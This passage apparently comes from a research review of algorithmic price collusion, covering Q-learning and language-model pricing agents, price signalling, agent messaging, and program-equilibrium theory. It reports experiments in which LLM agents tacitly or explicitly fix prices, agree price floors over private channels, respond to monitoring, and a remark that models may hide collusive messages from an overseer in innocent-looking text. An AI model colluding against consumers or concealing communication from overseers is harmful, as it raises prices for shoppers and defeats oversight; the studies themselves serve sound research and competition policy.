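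Calvano and colleagues' policy article summarises an earlier version of Klein's results. With six possible prices, profits ended up roughly midway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Some pairs of sellers settled on one high price. Others fell into an Edgeworth cycle, in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until the price is so low that one of them jumps back to the top and the undercutting starts again. With 12 or 100 possible prices, the average price was higher and cycles were more common.

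The cycles partly support Ezrachi and Stucke, because average prices are above the competitive level even though the sellers have sent no messages. But the sellers spend most of the cycle undercutting each other, which visible prices were supposed to prevent. Prices recover because one seller raises its price first and loses sales for a while.

### Language models with no channel between them

Fish and colleagues asked whether already trained programs would avoid the long learning period that makes Q-learning hard to use in practice. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five language models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. They had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not given the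 demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and it could not send messages.

Fish and colleagues tested two instructions in 21 runs each. Both told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second added that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more. With the first instruction, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain works out to about 55%. The reminder gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first instruction whether undercutting sells more, the agents always said yes.

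To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round and replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. So the notes influence prices, but only modestly compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Of more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned price wars.

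The agents' retaliation was mild. With the first instruction, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent typically cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. If the rival kept its price down, the response would grow to about 2 cents. Responses were even smaller with the second instruction. Both were far weaker than the instant matching in Ezrachi and Stucke's argument, and would not deter a seller that set out to undercut. These estimates come from ordinary play, so a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Prices seem to have stayed high because neither agent tried very hard to lower them.

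So it matters who the rival is. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the seller that had been reminded about undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. The rival's price was also lower than when both sellers had the rival's instructions.

### What happened with newer models

The result has held up in 2026, though usually in a weaker form. In February, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the first instruction with GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit gain about 43%. GPT-4 had come close to the monopoly profit with the same instruction.

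*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports a replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The first instruction again led to higher prices than the second, and 76% of the runs with the first instruction ended above the competitive price. With the second instruction, the average price was below the competitive level. Whether two agents that don't communicate collude can therefore depend on one sentence in their instructions, so it is hard to give a general figure for how much language models collude.

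The choice of model matters at least as much. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested the cheapest models from four developers in markets with four sellers, using one short instruction, no messages and 200 rounds. When all four sellers ran Anthropic's Claude, the profit gain averaged 79%. With Google's Gemini it was 72%, with DeepSeek 24%, and with OpenAI's GPT it was below zero. GPT's gain was negative because of overpricing rather than competition. In most runs its agents' prices drifted far above the monopoly level, so sellers lost customers and shoppers paid more than a cartel would charge.

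Gemini and Claude did not reach high prices by working out the monopoly price. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, in every run. Prices then came down for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The instructions gave a cost of 1.00 and a maximum price of 5.00, and 3.00 is halfway between them. If the models were starting from round numbers like this one, they may have ended up near the monopoly price partly because of where that price happened to be in this market.

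### Mixed software and simple markets

Nearly all of these experiments pair a program with a copy of itself, which favors silent collusion because copies tend to start in similar places and react in similar ways. Competing firms may well buy their software from different suppliers, so *Who Leads and Who Collects* also tested markets with a mix of models. Using different models did not prevent collusion on its own. The average profit gain was 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% in markets with a single model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

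Results varied widely around this average, though. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a profit gain of 92%, the highest of any combination, and the price settled in all 20 runs. This comes close to the result that would refute the sceptics, because the four sellers used models from two developers, exchanged no messages, and took a number of rounds that a shop repricing daily would complete in under seven months. It falls short because each seller had one rival using the same model. When all four sellers used different models, the average profit gain was only 2%, and half the runs ended near the competitive price. These were the cheapest models, with reasoning set as low as possible, and the researchers do not expect the ranking to last.

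The mixed markets also bear on the claim that retaliation removes the gain from undercutting. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18% of the time. Prices stayed high even though these sellers rarely retaliated, but the sellers that undercut earned more. In markets shared with Gemini, DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and had a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers.

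Something similar seems to happen when firms choose quantities instead of prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) replicates an earlier finding that language-model firms selling two products divide the market between them, each withdrawing from the product the other can make more cheaply. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much in this setting as pairs of the same model.

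Most of the price-setting experiments use simple markets in which each seller has one product, costs never change, demand follows a fixed formula, and no one enters or leaves. Random demand made little difference for either Q-learning programs or GPT-4, so noise alone may not be a serious obstacle to collusion. Entry seems to matter more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* added a third seller that drew its price at random around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the first instruction, the two DeepSeek agents' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, below the new market's competitive price of 1.38. There were only seven runs of each kind, but this weakness is expected under Ezrachi and Stucke's own conditions, because the newcomer took no part in the arrangement and did not respond to the other two sellers.

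## Whether pricing algorithms can signal to or talk with each other

The new seller that broke up the two DeepSeek agents' arrangement charged random prices, so the other sellers could not have influenced what it charged. Most rivals do react to each other, and a reaction can carry a message. If programs can propose a price and accept or refuse one, it matters much less that they cannot talk as people do. The crudest way to make and answer such proposals is through the prices themselves. Programs might also learn a code of their own, and language models can write messages to each other.

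### A price rise as a proposal

Signalling is conveying an intention through an observable act, such as a brief price rise that invites rivals to follow. Suppose two sellers in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used both charge the competitive price of 1.47, and one of them raises its price to the monopoly level of 1.93. The demand formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
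|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Leader at 1.93, rival at 1.47 | 0.118 | 0.368 |
| Both at 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

The price rise costs the leader 0.105, nearly half its profit, in every round that the rival doesn't follow. If the rival follows, each seller gains 0.114 per round, so one round at the high price makes up for one round of leading alone. If the high price would then last 30 rounds, the attempt is worthwhile even with only a 3% chance that the rival follows.

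The rival has less reason to cooperate. While the leader stays at 1.93, the rival earns 0.368 by doing nothing and would earn only 0.337 by following. It gains from following only if it expects the leader to give up soon otherwise, because its profit would then fall back to 0.223. So the rival has to believe that the rise will be short unless it follows. To create that belief, the leader can raise its price, wait long enough for the rival to notice, and lower it again if the rival doesn't follow. After a few attempts, the rival can work out that the high price lasts only if it follows.

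With four sellers, one that raises its price alone gives up 77% of its competitive profit, and it gains only if all three rivals follow. If one rival stayed at the competitive price, it would earn 0.27, compared with 0.20 if it followed. The three sellers at the high price would earn 0.05 each, less than the 0.08 they earned before the price increase.

People have signalled to each other through prices in a real market. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, followed the price of every petrol station in Perth, Western Australia, for 15 years. Stations there must fix their prices for a day at a time, so a station that raises its price alone is stuck with the higher price until the next morning. BP, one of the largest chains, still led price rises. Over about three years of price leadership and experiments, the big chains settled into a weekly pattern in which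 prices jumped on Thursdays, then fell by two cents a litre each day. Retail margins grew. Using a fixed weekday and a round number of cents probably helped, because rivals could easily recognise them.

Software can make the same proposal far more cheaply. A seller that has to hold its price for a day loses 47% of that day's profit if it raises the price and its rival doesn't follow. If both sellers reprice every ten minutes and customers arrive evenly, a ten-minute rise costs about 0.3% of a day's profit. Trying this once a day for a year would cost little more than one day's profit, and less if the seller did it at three in the morning, when fewer customers are buying. But the rival has to see the rise, and if it checks prices once an hour, it has a one-in-six chance of seeing one that lasts ten minutes.

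A signal that costs the sender little is weak evidence of its intentions. A chain that gives up half a day's profit by raising its price is plainly serious, but a ten-minute rise could be a mistake, a test or a malfunction. As the cost approaches zero, the signal becomes cheap talk and works only if the rival's program already tends to follow price rises.

### Fares that nobody could buy yet

US airlines found a way to propose fares to each other without losing sales. They sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, owned by a group of airlines, which passed them on to the computer systems that travel agents used. A fare could carry a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy at that price, and a last ticket date. In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued the company and eight airlines, alleging that the airlines used these dates to negotiate prices.

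By the department's account, an airline would file a higher fare that took effect a couple of weeks later, so it lost no passengers in the meantime. If rivals filed the same increase, the airline let the fare take effect, and if they didn't, it postponed or withdrew the fare. The airlines could go back and forth like this until all of them had filed the same fare for the same day.

Airlines could also use the filings to threaten each other. If a rival offered a discount on a route that mattered to an airline, the airline could file an equally low fare on one of the rival's best routes, with the same footnote code as the discount and an early last ticket date. The rival could then see which discount had provoked the low fare, and that the fare would end if the discount did.

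The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing and gave up most uses of these dates and codes. The settlement may not have helped travellers much. Amalia Miller's *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010) found that fares fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement. Fares may have risen again because the airlines no longer needed the dates once they had learned to coordinate, much as Fonseca and Normann's groups of four students kept prices high after their chat ended.

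The airline system could carry a price, a date, a condition and a reference to another route, which is an unusually large amount of information for a price channel. An ordinary online shop shows only its current prices. Any data feed that lists future prices, or has spare fields that rivals can read, would give pricing software a channel closer to the one the airlines had.

### Programs on the receiving end

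A rule that matches a rival's price can act as a reply to the rival's signal. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) gave people a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. Each person set a starting price between 2 and 10 and chose how the program should respond to winning or losing the customer, such as by matching or undercutting the rival. Pairs of these programs then competed for 50 periods, taking turns to change prices, and the seller with the lower price got the buyer. Participants could not communicate or change their rules midway.

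Prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. Most of the increase came from higher starting prices and more lenient rules, and the average price hardly changed within a match. So the starting price served as a proposal, and a matching rule served as automatic acceptance. Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models use the same dashboard. Models that reason before answering often chose tit-for-tat and ended up with substantially higher prices than people did. Models that did not reason first undercut more and ended up with low prices.

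Learning programs can respond very differently. The Q-learning pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained responded to a forced price rise with a price war. A seller that proposed a higher price to one of them would have lost sales first by leading and again in the price war. A Q-learning program stores a table entry for each combination of prices, with no general representation of an offer, and the entries for unusual combinations depend on what followed them in training.

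### Codes that programs learn

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) tests whether two simple learning programs can give meaning to signals that start out with none. It uses a standard economic model of communication that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The paper mentions a similar case in some US spectrum auctions, where bidders used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which licences they wanted.

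One program, the sender, sees a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and picks one of 21 messages. The other, the receiver, sees only the message and picks a number $a$. Their payoffs are

$$u_{\text{receiver}}=-(a-\theta)^2,\qquad u_{\text{sender}}=-(a-\theta-b)^2.$$

The receiver does best by guessing $\theta$ exactly. The sender does best if the guess is too high by $b$, the bias. Sending a message does not itself lower the sender's payoff.

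A sender with no bias gains by being accurate. As the bias grows, the sender gains by exaggerating, so a sensible receiver discounts its messages. In the textbook version, where $\theta$ can take any value between 0 and 1, a sender with a bias of 0.1 can credibly convey only whether $\theta$ is below or above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, the sender is indifferent between the two messages because the receiver would respond to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, and both are 0.25 away from the sender's preferred response of 0.4. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no message is credible. At any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the theory does not guarantee that communication will start.

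Condorelli and Furlan started both programs with tables of random numbers and ran the game 1,000 times at each level of bias. The programs learned to communicate about as well as the most informative equilibrium allows, and where that equilibrium allows only partial communication, they conveyed somewhat more than theory predicts. People playing such games communicate substantially less. When Condorelli and Furlan randomly matched several senders and receivers, learning took longer, but every sender ended up using the same code and every receiver understood it.

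This weakens one of Dorner's reasons for doubting that programs can collude, which is that nobody has given them a common code. It also suggests that a program could interpret signals from a rival program it had never encountered, if both had learned in the same population. Two firms that train their software separately would not meet that condition.

The experiment doesn't include a market, however, and making a promise differs from sharing a fact. A seller gains when its rival charges a high price, whether or not it means to charge one itself. In a single round, honest sellers and cheats would therefore both send the message "I will charge 1.93", and it would convey nothing. Only repeated play, in which rivals can punish a broken promise, could make such a message informative. The result carries over more easily to sellers that need to pool facts, such as their costs or how much a customer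 values a product. Condorelli and Furlan themselves suggest this for bidders with private valuations.

Learning a code is also slow. Their programs were still experimenting after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Learning would be even slower in a pricing game, because the programs would have to learn the code and the prices together. In the two-seller market with 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. If each seller could attach one yes-or-no message to its price, there would be four times as many situations and twice as many possible moves, so the table would grow to 27,000 entries.

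### Sellers that can write to each other

Language models already share a language, so they can skip all of this. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested what happens when sellers can talk to each other. Five sellers and five buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. In half the sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to collude.

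Sellers that could send messages kept their asking prices above 90, and those prices grew more alike over time. Silent sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after about ten rounds. But the sellers that could talk earned less:

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | 90.52 | 87.71 |
| Total profit of the five sellers | 451 | 613 |
| Lots sold, estimated from profit and price | about 43 | about 79 |

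Neither group did well, since five sellers that each sold one lot every round at 90 would have made 1,500 in total. The buyers were also language models and could refuse to trade, and the sellers that sent messages seem to have coordinated on prices that drove many of them away. The gap in profit may also be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 381 to 521 for the sellers with messages and from 385 to 919 for the silent ones. The experiment is better evidence that messages change sellers' asking prices than that they make collusion profitable.

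In further sessions, Agrawal and colleagues warned the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages, and the average trade price fell to 86. They also tried a message, supposedly from the chief executive, that threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins. Prices rose to 96, with or without an overseer. The sellers were partly following instructions, though, because the same message said that management was scoring them on the average price of their trades. Oversight of this kind also depends on the overseer recognising collusive messages, which language models may be able to conceal in innocent-looking text.

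Other experiments found more successful cartels. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes eight-round auctions with three sellers and three buyers. Every model tested used the message channel to negotiate and enforce price floors. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each aimed to maximise their own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round, and one had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

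When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel between the agents, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed those prices. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching alone doesn't prove it. Competing sellers with identical costs also end up at the same price, so the test is how high that price is.

Anthropic attributes such results partly to agents acting alike when they share a model and a similar situation. In one of its software projects, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of code the same name. This tendency helps copies of one model settle on a price, but it can also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Anthropic's agents all betrayed each other at the same time even though they could communicate.

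The content of the agents' messages may matter as well. In Cooper and Kühn's experiments with people, communication supported collusion most when it included threats. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) added a message channel to a market with two traders run by language models. Of the messages from one model, Qwen3-8B, 71% proposed acting together, but more of them suggested trading more (44%) than trading less (25%). Across four runs with two models, no message contained words such as "punish", "retaliate" or "cheat". However, these models were small, with about seven and eight billion parameters, and the agents in the LessWrong auctions did enforce their floors. The evidence on threats is therefore mixed, and the results may depend on the model.

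Messages can also help people cooperate with programs. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. Whether people cooperated with the program depended mainly on communication, and a single exchange was enough. If that carries over to pricing, a shopkeeper who sets prices by hand could quickly reach an understanding with a rival's chatbot.

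In many of the pricing games in the previous section, silent agents already came close to the monopoly profit, so a message channel could add little. A better test would be a market in which silent agents fail to collude, such as the one with four different models and an average profit gain of 2%. *Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026) contains the records of a similar experiment. In each of 240 groups, three sellers set prices for 30 rounds. The sellers were either one agent each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google or three copies of a Google model, and six conditions varied how often they could chat. The design copies an earlier experiment with people, so researchers can compare the two directly. The description of the data reports no results.

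### When the programs do not match

Signals and messages work only if the receiver responds to them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) paired language models with Q-learning programs to see whether they could coordinate. The language-model agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and could see both sellers' past prices. Two of these agents, paired with each other, settled at an average price of 1.80 after about 195 rounds. One of them then faced a Q-learning program that had already trained against another Q-learning program until its Q-table stopped changing.

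When a language model and a Q-learning program competed in 20 runs of 1,000 rounds, prices never settled. In one run the language model held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it was doing so to foster cooperation. The Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually lowered its price to 1.51. Keppo and colleagues conclude that Q-learning programs cannot interpret such signals, and they suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of software.

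Part of this failure comes from the definition of success. A pair counted as coordinated only if its prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, which is hard for a program whose price keeps jumping. The lower of the two final prices was still, on average, 8% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program kept learning during the match, and 2% above it when the program's table was frozen. So shoppers may pay a little more even when the programs fail to coordinate.

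Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of language-model sellers and reported that collusion weakened with four and disappeared with five. But they measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows, so this benchmark understates collusion in larger markets. The table adds a comparison with the correct benchmark.

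| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Above that price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest price) | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | not within 1,000 |

By this measure, four sellers raised prices as much as two did, and five still charged at least 15% too much. But four sellers took nearly three times as long to settle as two did, which supports the sceptics' view that coordination is harder in larger groups.

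The most striking result came from the three-seller market, where the agents averaged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price, with almost no variation across ten runs. Judged by price alone, this is full collusion without any messages. But the agents were copies of one model and may have settled on 2.00 because it is a round number. With four sellers, the same agents priced far below the monopoly price of 2.05, while Gemini agents settled on 3.00, another round number.

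A mismatch in model size affected prices less than a mismatch in patience. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the price stayed at 1.78, although it took more than twice as long to settle. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried many prices and eventually followed. The larger model then priced slightly below the smaller one and took the bigger share of sales. When one of two otherwise identical agents was instructed to consider only current profit, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.62.

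### Leading without meaning to

In markets that mix models from different developers, the seller that leads prices up may gain the least from the increase. *Who Leads and Who Collects* explains this with the economic theory of price leadership. Followers depend on the leader to keep its price high, but they charge slightly less and take some of its sales, so they earn more than the leader does.

Gemini was the leader in that experiment. Two DeepSeek sellers and two Gemini sellers reached a profit gain of 73%, compared with 24% for four DeepSeek sellers. Claude did not have this effect. Two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached 33%, below the 52% average of the markets in which each model played only itself. Claude opened at a lower price than Gemini, and in the first 30 rounds DeepSeek answered nearly two-thirds of new undercuts with a cut of its own, so prices had further to fall before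 they settled. None of these effects is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one of them.

Sellers running DeepSeek earned more than the Claude or Gemini sellers they shared a market with, Claude sellers earned more than Gemini sellers, and all three earned more than sellers running OpenAI's GPT. Gemini and Claude usually charged exactly the same price, but Claude earned more in all six runs where their profits differed.

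Gemini's high prices were not proposals like those in the two-seller example. Its agents opened at the same price whoever their rivals were. A proposal works only if the sender withdraws it when a rival won't follow, and Gemini seldom did that once prices had settled. Its rivals were therefore in the position of the seller that earns 0.368 by staying below a leader that never gives up.

GPT had a different effect. Its agents moved a little towards their rivals' prices each round, the rivals responded, and prices kept shifting. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT and in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. The instability didn't necessarily help shoppers. In markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, prices settled in one run out of 20, yet the average price was 2.06, almost exactly what a monopolist would charge.

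## Whether pricing algorithms can work out each other's strategies

A seller that knew its rival's pricing rule could predict how the rival would respond to any price, and would not have to guess what a brief price rise meant. Decoding means inferring such a rule from a program's behavior or its code. In 2015 the economist Bruno Salcedo developed a much-cited model in which decoding makes collusion inevitable under certain conditions. In the model, described in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo 2016), each firm commits to a pricing program for a while, its rival may get to read that program, and firms get chances to replace their programs at random times.

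### A matching rule as an offer

Salcedo's introductory example has two firms, two possible prices and two days. The table shows what a firm earns in a day.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges high | 2 | 0 |
| Firm charges low | 3 | 1 |

On any single day, a firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Suppose firm 1 has installed tit-for-tat, a rule that starts low and then copies whatever firm 2 charged the day before. On the first day, firm 2 reads this rule and can choose its own. There is a probability $\mu$ that firm 1 can replace its rule overnight.

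If firm 2 charges the low price on the first day, it earns 1. On the second day it earns 1 if tit-for-tat is still running and at most 3 if firm 1 has replaced it. Its total is at most

$$1+(1-\mu)\cdot 1+\mu\cdot 3=2+2\mu.$$

If firm 2 charges the high price on the first day, it earns nothing that day. But tit-for-tat will then charge the high price on the second day, when firm 2 can undercut it and earn 3. Even if firm 1 has replaced its rule, firm 2 can earn at least 1. Its total is at least

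$$0+(1-\mu)\cdot 3+\mu\cdot 1=3-2\mu.$$

The high price is better for firm 2 whenever $\mu$ is below 1/4. At $\mu=0.1$, for example, firm 2 expects at least 2.8 from raising its price and at most 2.2 from keeping it low.

Firm 1 risks nothing by installing tit-for-tat, which follows a rival's price rise. If firm 2 charges the low price on both days, firm 1 earns 2, as it would by competing. If firm 2 charges the high price at least once, firm 1 earns at least 3. Either firm can use this rule, so in every equilibrium they earn more between them than the competitive total of 4.

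Firm 2 accepts the offer only to cheat on the last day, so this is still far from a cartel. Salcedo's full model has no last day. Customers arrive one at a time, firms can charge any price, and a program can be any rule with a finite memory. A firm can install a rule that charges a high price as long as its rival cooperates and zero forever if the rival deviates. The rival reads the rule, expects it to stay in place for a long time, and does best by going along with it. Since either firm could do this at its next chance to revise, neither has to accept a much lower profit than such a rule would earn it.

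Salcedo concludes that once both firms have had a chance to revise their algorithms, their joint profits will almost certainly be close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium. The result requires that firms can decode each other's algorithms, that customers arrive often enough for firms to care about future sales, and that revisions are rare compared with the rate at which firms discount the future. Rare revision makes the offer believable, because firm 2 would learn little from reading firm 1's algorithm if firm 1 could replace it at any moment.

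### Doubts about the assumptions

In *Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion*, Ittoo and Petit question whether a firm could decode a rival's program and instantly work out the best reply. They also object that the firms in Salcedo's model choose only between competing and imitating, whereas a realistic program would choose among many price levels, and that the model leaves out new competitors.

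The objection about a two-way choice applies to the introductory example but not to the full model. The other two objections are more serious. A newcomer that ignores the arrangement can ruin it, as the third seller did to the two DeepSeek agents. And if firms cannot decode each other's programs, they won't recognize tit-for-tat as an offer to cooperate.

### Sellers that revise in turn

In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) replace reading a rival's code with price experiments that a firm could run in practice. Each of two sellers uses a rule that sets its price based on the rival's current price and reacts almost instantly. When a seller gets a chance to revise its rule, it first tries out prices by hand and watches how the rival's program responds. With $K$ possible prices, $K$ trials reveal the whole rule. Salcedo's programs can keep track of customers as well as prices,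 but Lamba and Zhuk's react only to prices, which rivals can see.

With two prices there are only four rules: always low, always high, tit-for-tat, and its reverse. Suppose seller A always charges the low price. In an ordinary repeated game, seller B can do no better than charge the low price too, and competition lasts forever. In this model, B can install tit-for-tat without losing profit, because tit-for-tat also charges the low price against A's rule. When A next revises its rule, it finds that B will match a high price at once. A then installs tit-for-tat too, starting with the high price, and both sellers earn the monopoly profit from then on. B foresees this, so always charging the low price cannot be its best reply.

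The monopoly price is the only outcome whenever a seller gains less by undercutting a rival at that price than it loses by being the only one to charge it. This condition holds easily in the simulated market used earlier, where the gain is 0.031 and the loss is 0.105. Lamba and Zhuk prove that it also holds for two standard demand formulas. With more than two prices, they prove only that both sellers earn at least the competitive profit and that at least one eventually earns about the monopoly profit or more.

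The two models differ most in how often firms revise. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, define an effective discount factor

$$\beta=\frac{\mu}{\mu+r},$$

where $\mu$ is now the average number of revisions per year and $r$ is the yearly interest rate. It measures how much weight a seller gives to what happens after the next revision. Salcedo proves that collusion is inevitable as $\beta$ approaches zero. At an interest rate of 5%, a $\beta$ of 0.1 means that a firm revises its program once in 180 years, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 means once in 20 years. A firm that revises five times a year has a $\beta$ of 0.99.

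Lamba and Zhuk used a computer to find every possible outcome for the payoffs in Salcedo's example. At a $\beta$ of 0.4, monopoly was the only one. At 0.85, which corresponds to one revision every three and a half years, many outcomes were possible, including lasting competition, so Salcedo's conclusion does not cover firms that update their software at a normal rate.

To restore the result, Lamba and Zhuk assume that a seller's reply depends only on the rival's current rule and not on how the two got there. Some degree of collusion is then inevitable at any $\beta$ in the two-price market. They defend the assumption by showing what competition would require without it. A seller that refuses a tit-for-tat offer gives up profit, so it will refuse only if it expects a reward later. In one sequence that would provide this reward, the sellers choose "always low" 13 times in a row, then "always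 high", then "always low" again, and continue irregularly. Lamba and Zhuk find it implausible that real firms would hold such beliefs. That is a reasonable judgement about deliberate strategy, but competition could also last because a firm never probes its rival's rule or misreads it.

### One fast seller and one that cannot collude

In both models, each seller thinks ahead. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) drops this assumption for one seller. The other seller's software reacts quickly and keeps to its rule for many periods. The seller that doesn't think ahead changes its price less often and cares only about current-period profit, which makes ordinary collusion impossible.

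In their main example, each firm sells $1-0.75p+0.5q$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $q$ its rival's, and costs are zero. Competing firms would each charge 1.00 and earn 0.75. In a cartel, each would charge 2.00 and earn 1.00. Suppose the fast firm can react instantly and is fully committed to charging 1.93 if the rival charges exactly 2.15, and otherwise charging whatever is most profitable given the rival's price.

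If the rival complies, it earns 0.76. If it doesn't, its best price is 1.14, the fast firm answers with 1.05, and the rival again earns 0.76, so it has no reason to disobey. The fast firm earns 1.21, more than its share of a cartel's profits, and shoppers are worse off than under a cartel. Brown and MacKay call this coercion because the rival gains almost nothing from the high prices.

| The first firm has | Its price | Its rival's price |
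|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 |

Nearly all of the effect on prices comes from combining commitment with speed. The fast firm would be tempted to undercut its rival's high price if it had not committed to its strategy, and it needs speed to punish the rival before the period ends. With ten slower rivals, prices in this extreme case are still 18% above the competitive level.

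The rival in this version has to understand the rule it faces. In another version, Brown and MacKay let the rival see only its own price and profit, and it keeps moving its price in whatever direction raises its profit. The fast firm uses a simpler rule, which works out to charging about 92% of the rival's price at all times.

If the rival raises its price from 1.00 to 1.10 while its competitor stays at 1.00, its profit falls from 0.75 to 0.74. Against the 92% rule, the same increase raises its profit from 0.71 to 0.75, because the fast firm's price goes up too. To the rival, customers seem less sensitive to price, so it keeps raising its price until it charges 1.73 and the fast firm charges 1.60. In Brown and MacKay's simulations with learning rivals, prices quickly reached this kind of outcome.

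So a seller can respond to a rule without working it out, or even knowing it exists, as long as the rule affects its profits. This answers part of Ittoo and Petit's objection. But it depends on the fast firm knowing enough about demand to choose a good rule, and on the rule staying fixed while the rival learns.

Xu studied the same kind of market from the learner's side in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*. Two firms start out with fixed pricing rules, and then one adopts a learning program. If the program fully learns the other firm's rule, neither price falls and both may rise. This holds for any rule that never sets a price above the rival's and never cuts the price when the rival raises its own. The firm that keeps its rule may gain more than the one that adopted the program, because its price stays lower. In Brown and MacKay's example, the learner charges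 1.73 and earns 0.87, while the firm with the rule charges 1.60 and earns 1.07. A firm with a fixed rule might therefore prefer to wait for its rival to adopt a learning program.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the extreme case of decoding, a program can read its rival's source code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) analyzes games, played only once, in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the others as text before it acts.

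In Salcedo's two-price market, a firm could submit a program that charges the high price if the other firm's program is identical to it, and the low price otherwise. If both firms submit this program, each earns 2. A firm that submits anything else faces the low price and earns at most 1. Collusion is then an equilibrium even though the firms never meet again, so it requires neither patience nor later punishment.

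Tennenholtz also proved that players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the two-price market that minimum is 1, which is what competing firms earn, so two programs that always charge the low price are also an equilibrium. Perfect decoding makes collusion possible, but the firms still have to settle on it. In Salcedo's model, the order of moves rules out competition, because one firm fixes its rule and the other then replies to it.

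Cooperation based on comparing text is also fragile, because two firms whose programs behave identically would end up in a price war if one programmer had added a blank line. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this reason, and study programs that run each other instead. Two programs that act alike then receive the same treatment. But if each program must run the other before deciding, neither ever finishes, which is the endless chain of predictions that Dorner described. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise copy what its opponent would do against it, which is tit-for-tat for a game played once.

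Firms normally keep their pricing code secret. Xu remarks that a firm might profit from revealing its pricing rule, but that doing so could raise antitrust concerns. Without such disclosure, a rival has to infer the rule from prices.

### Reading a rule from prices

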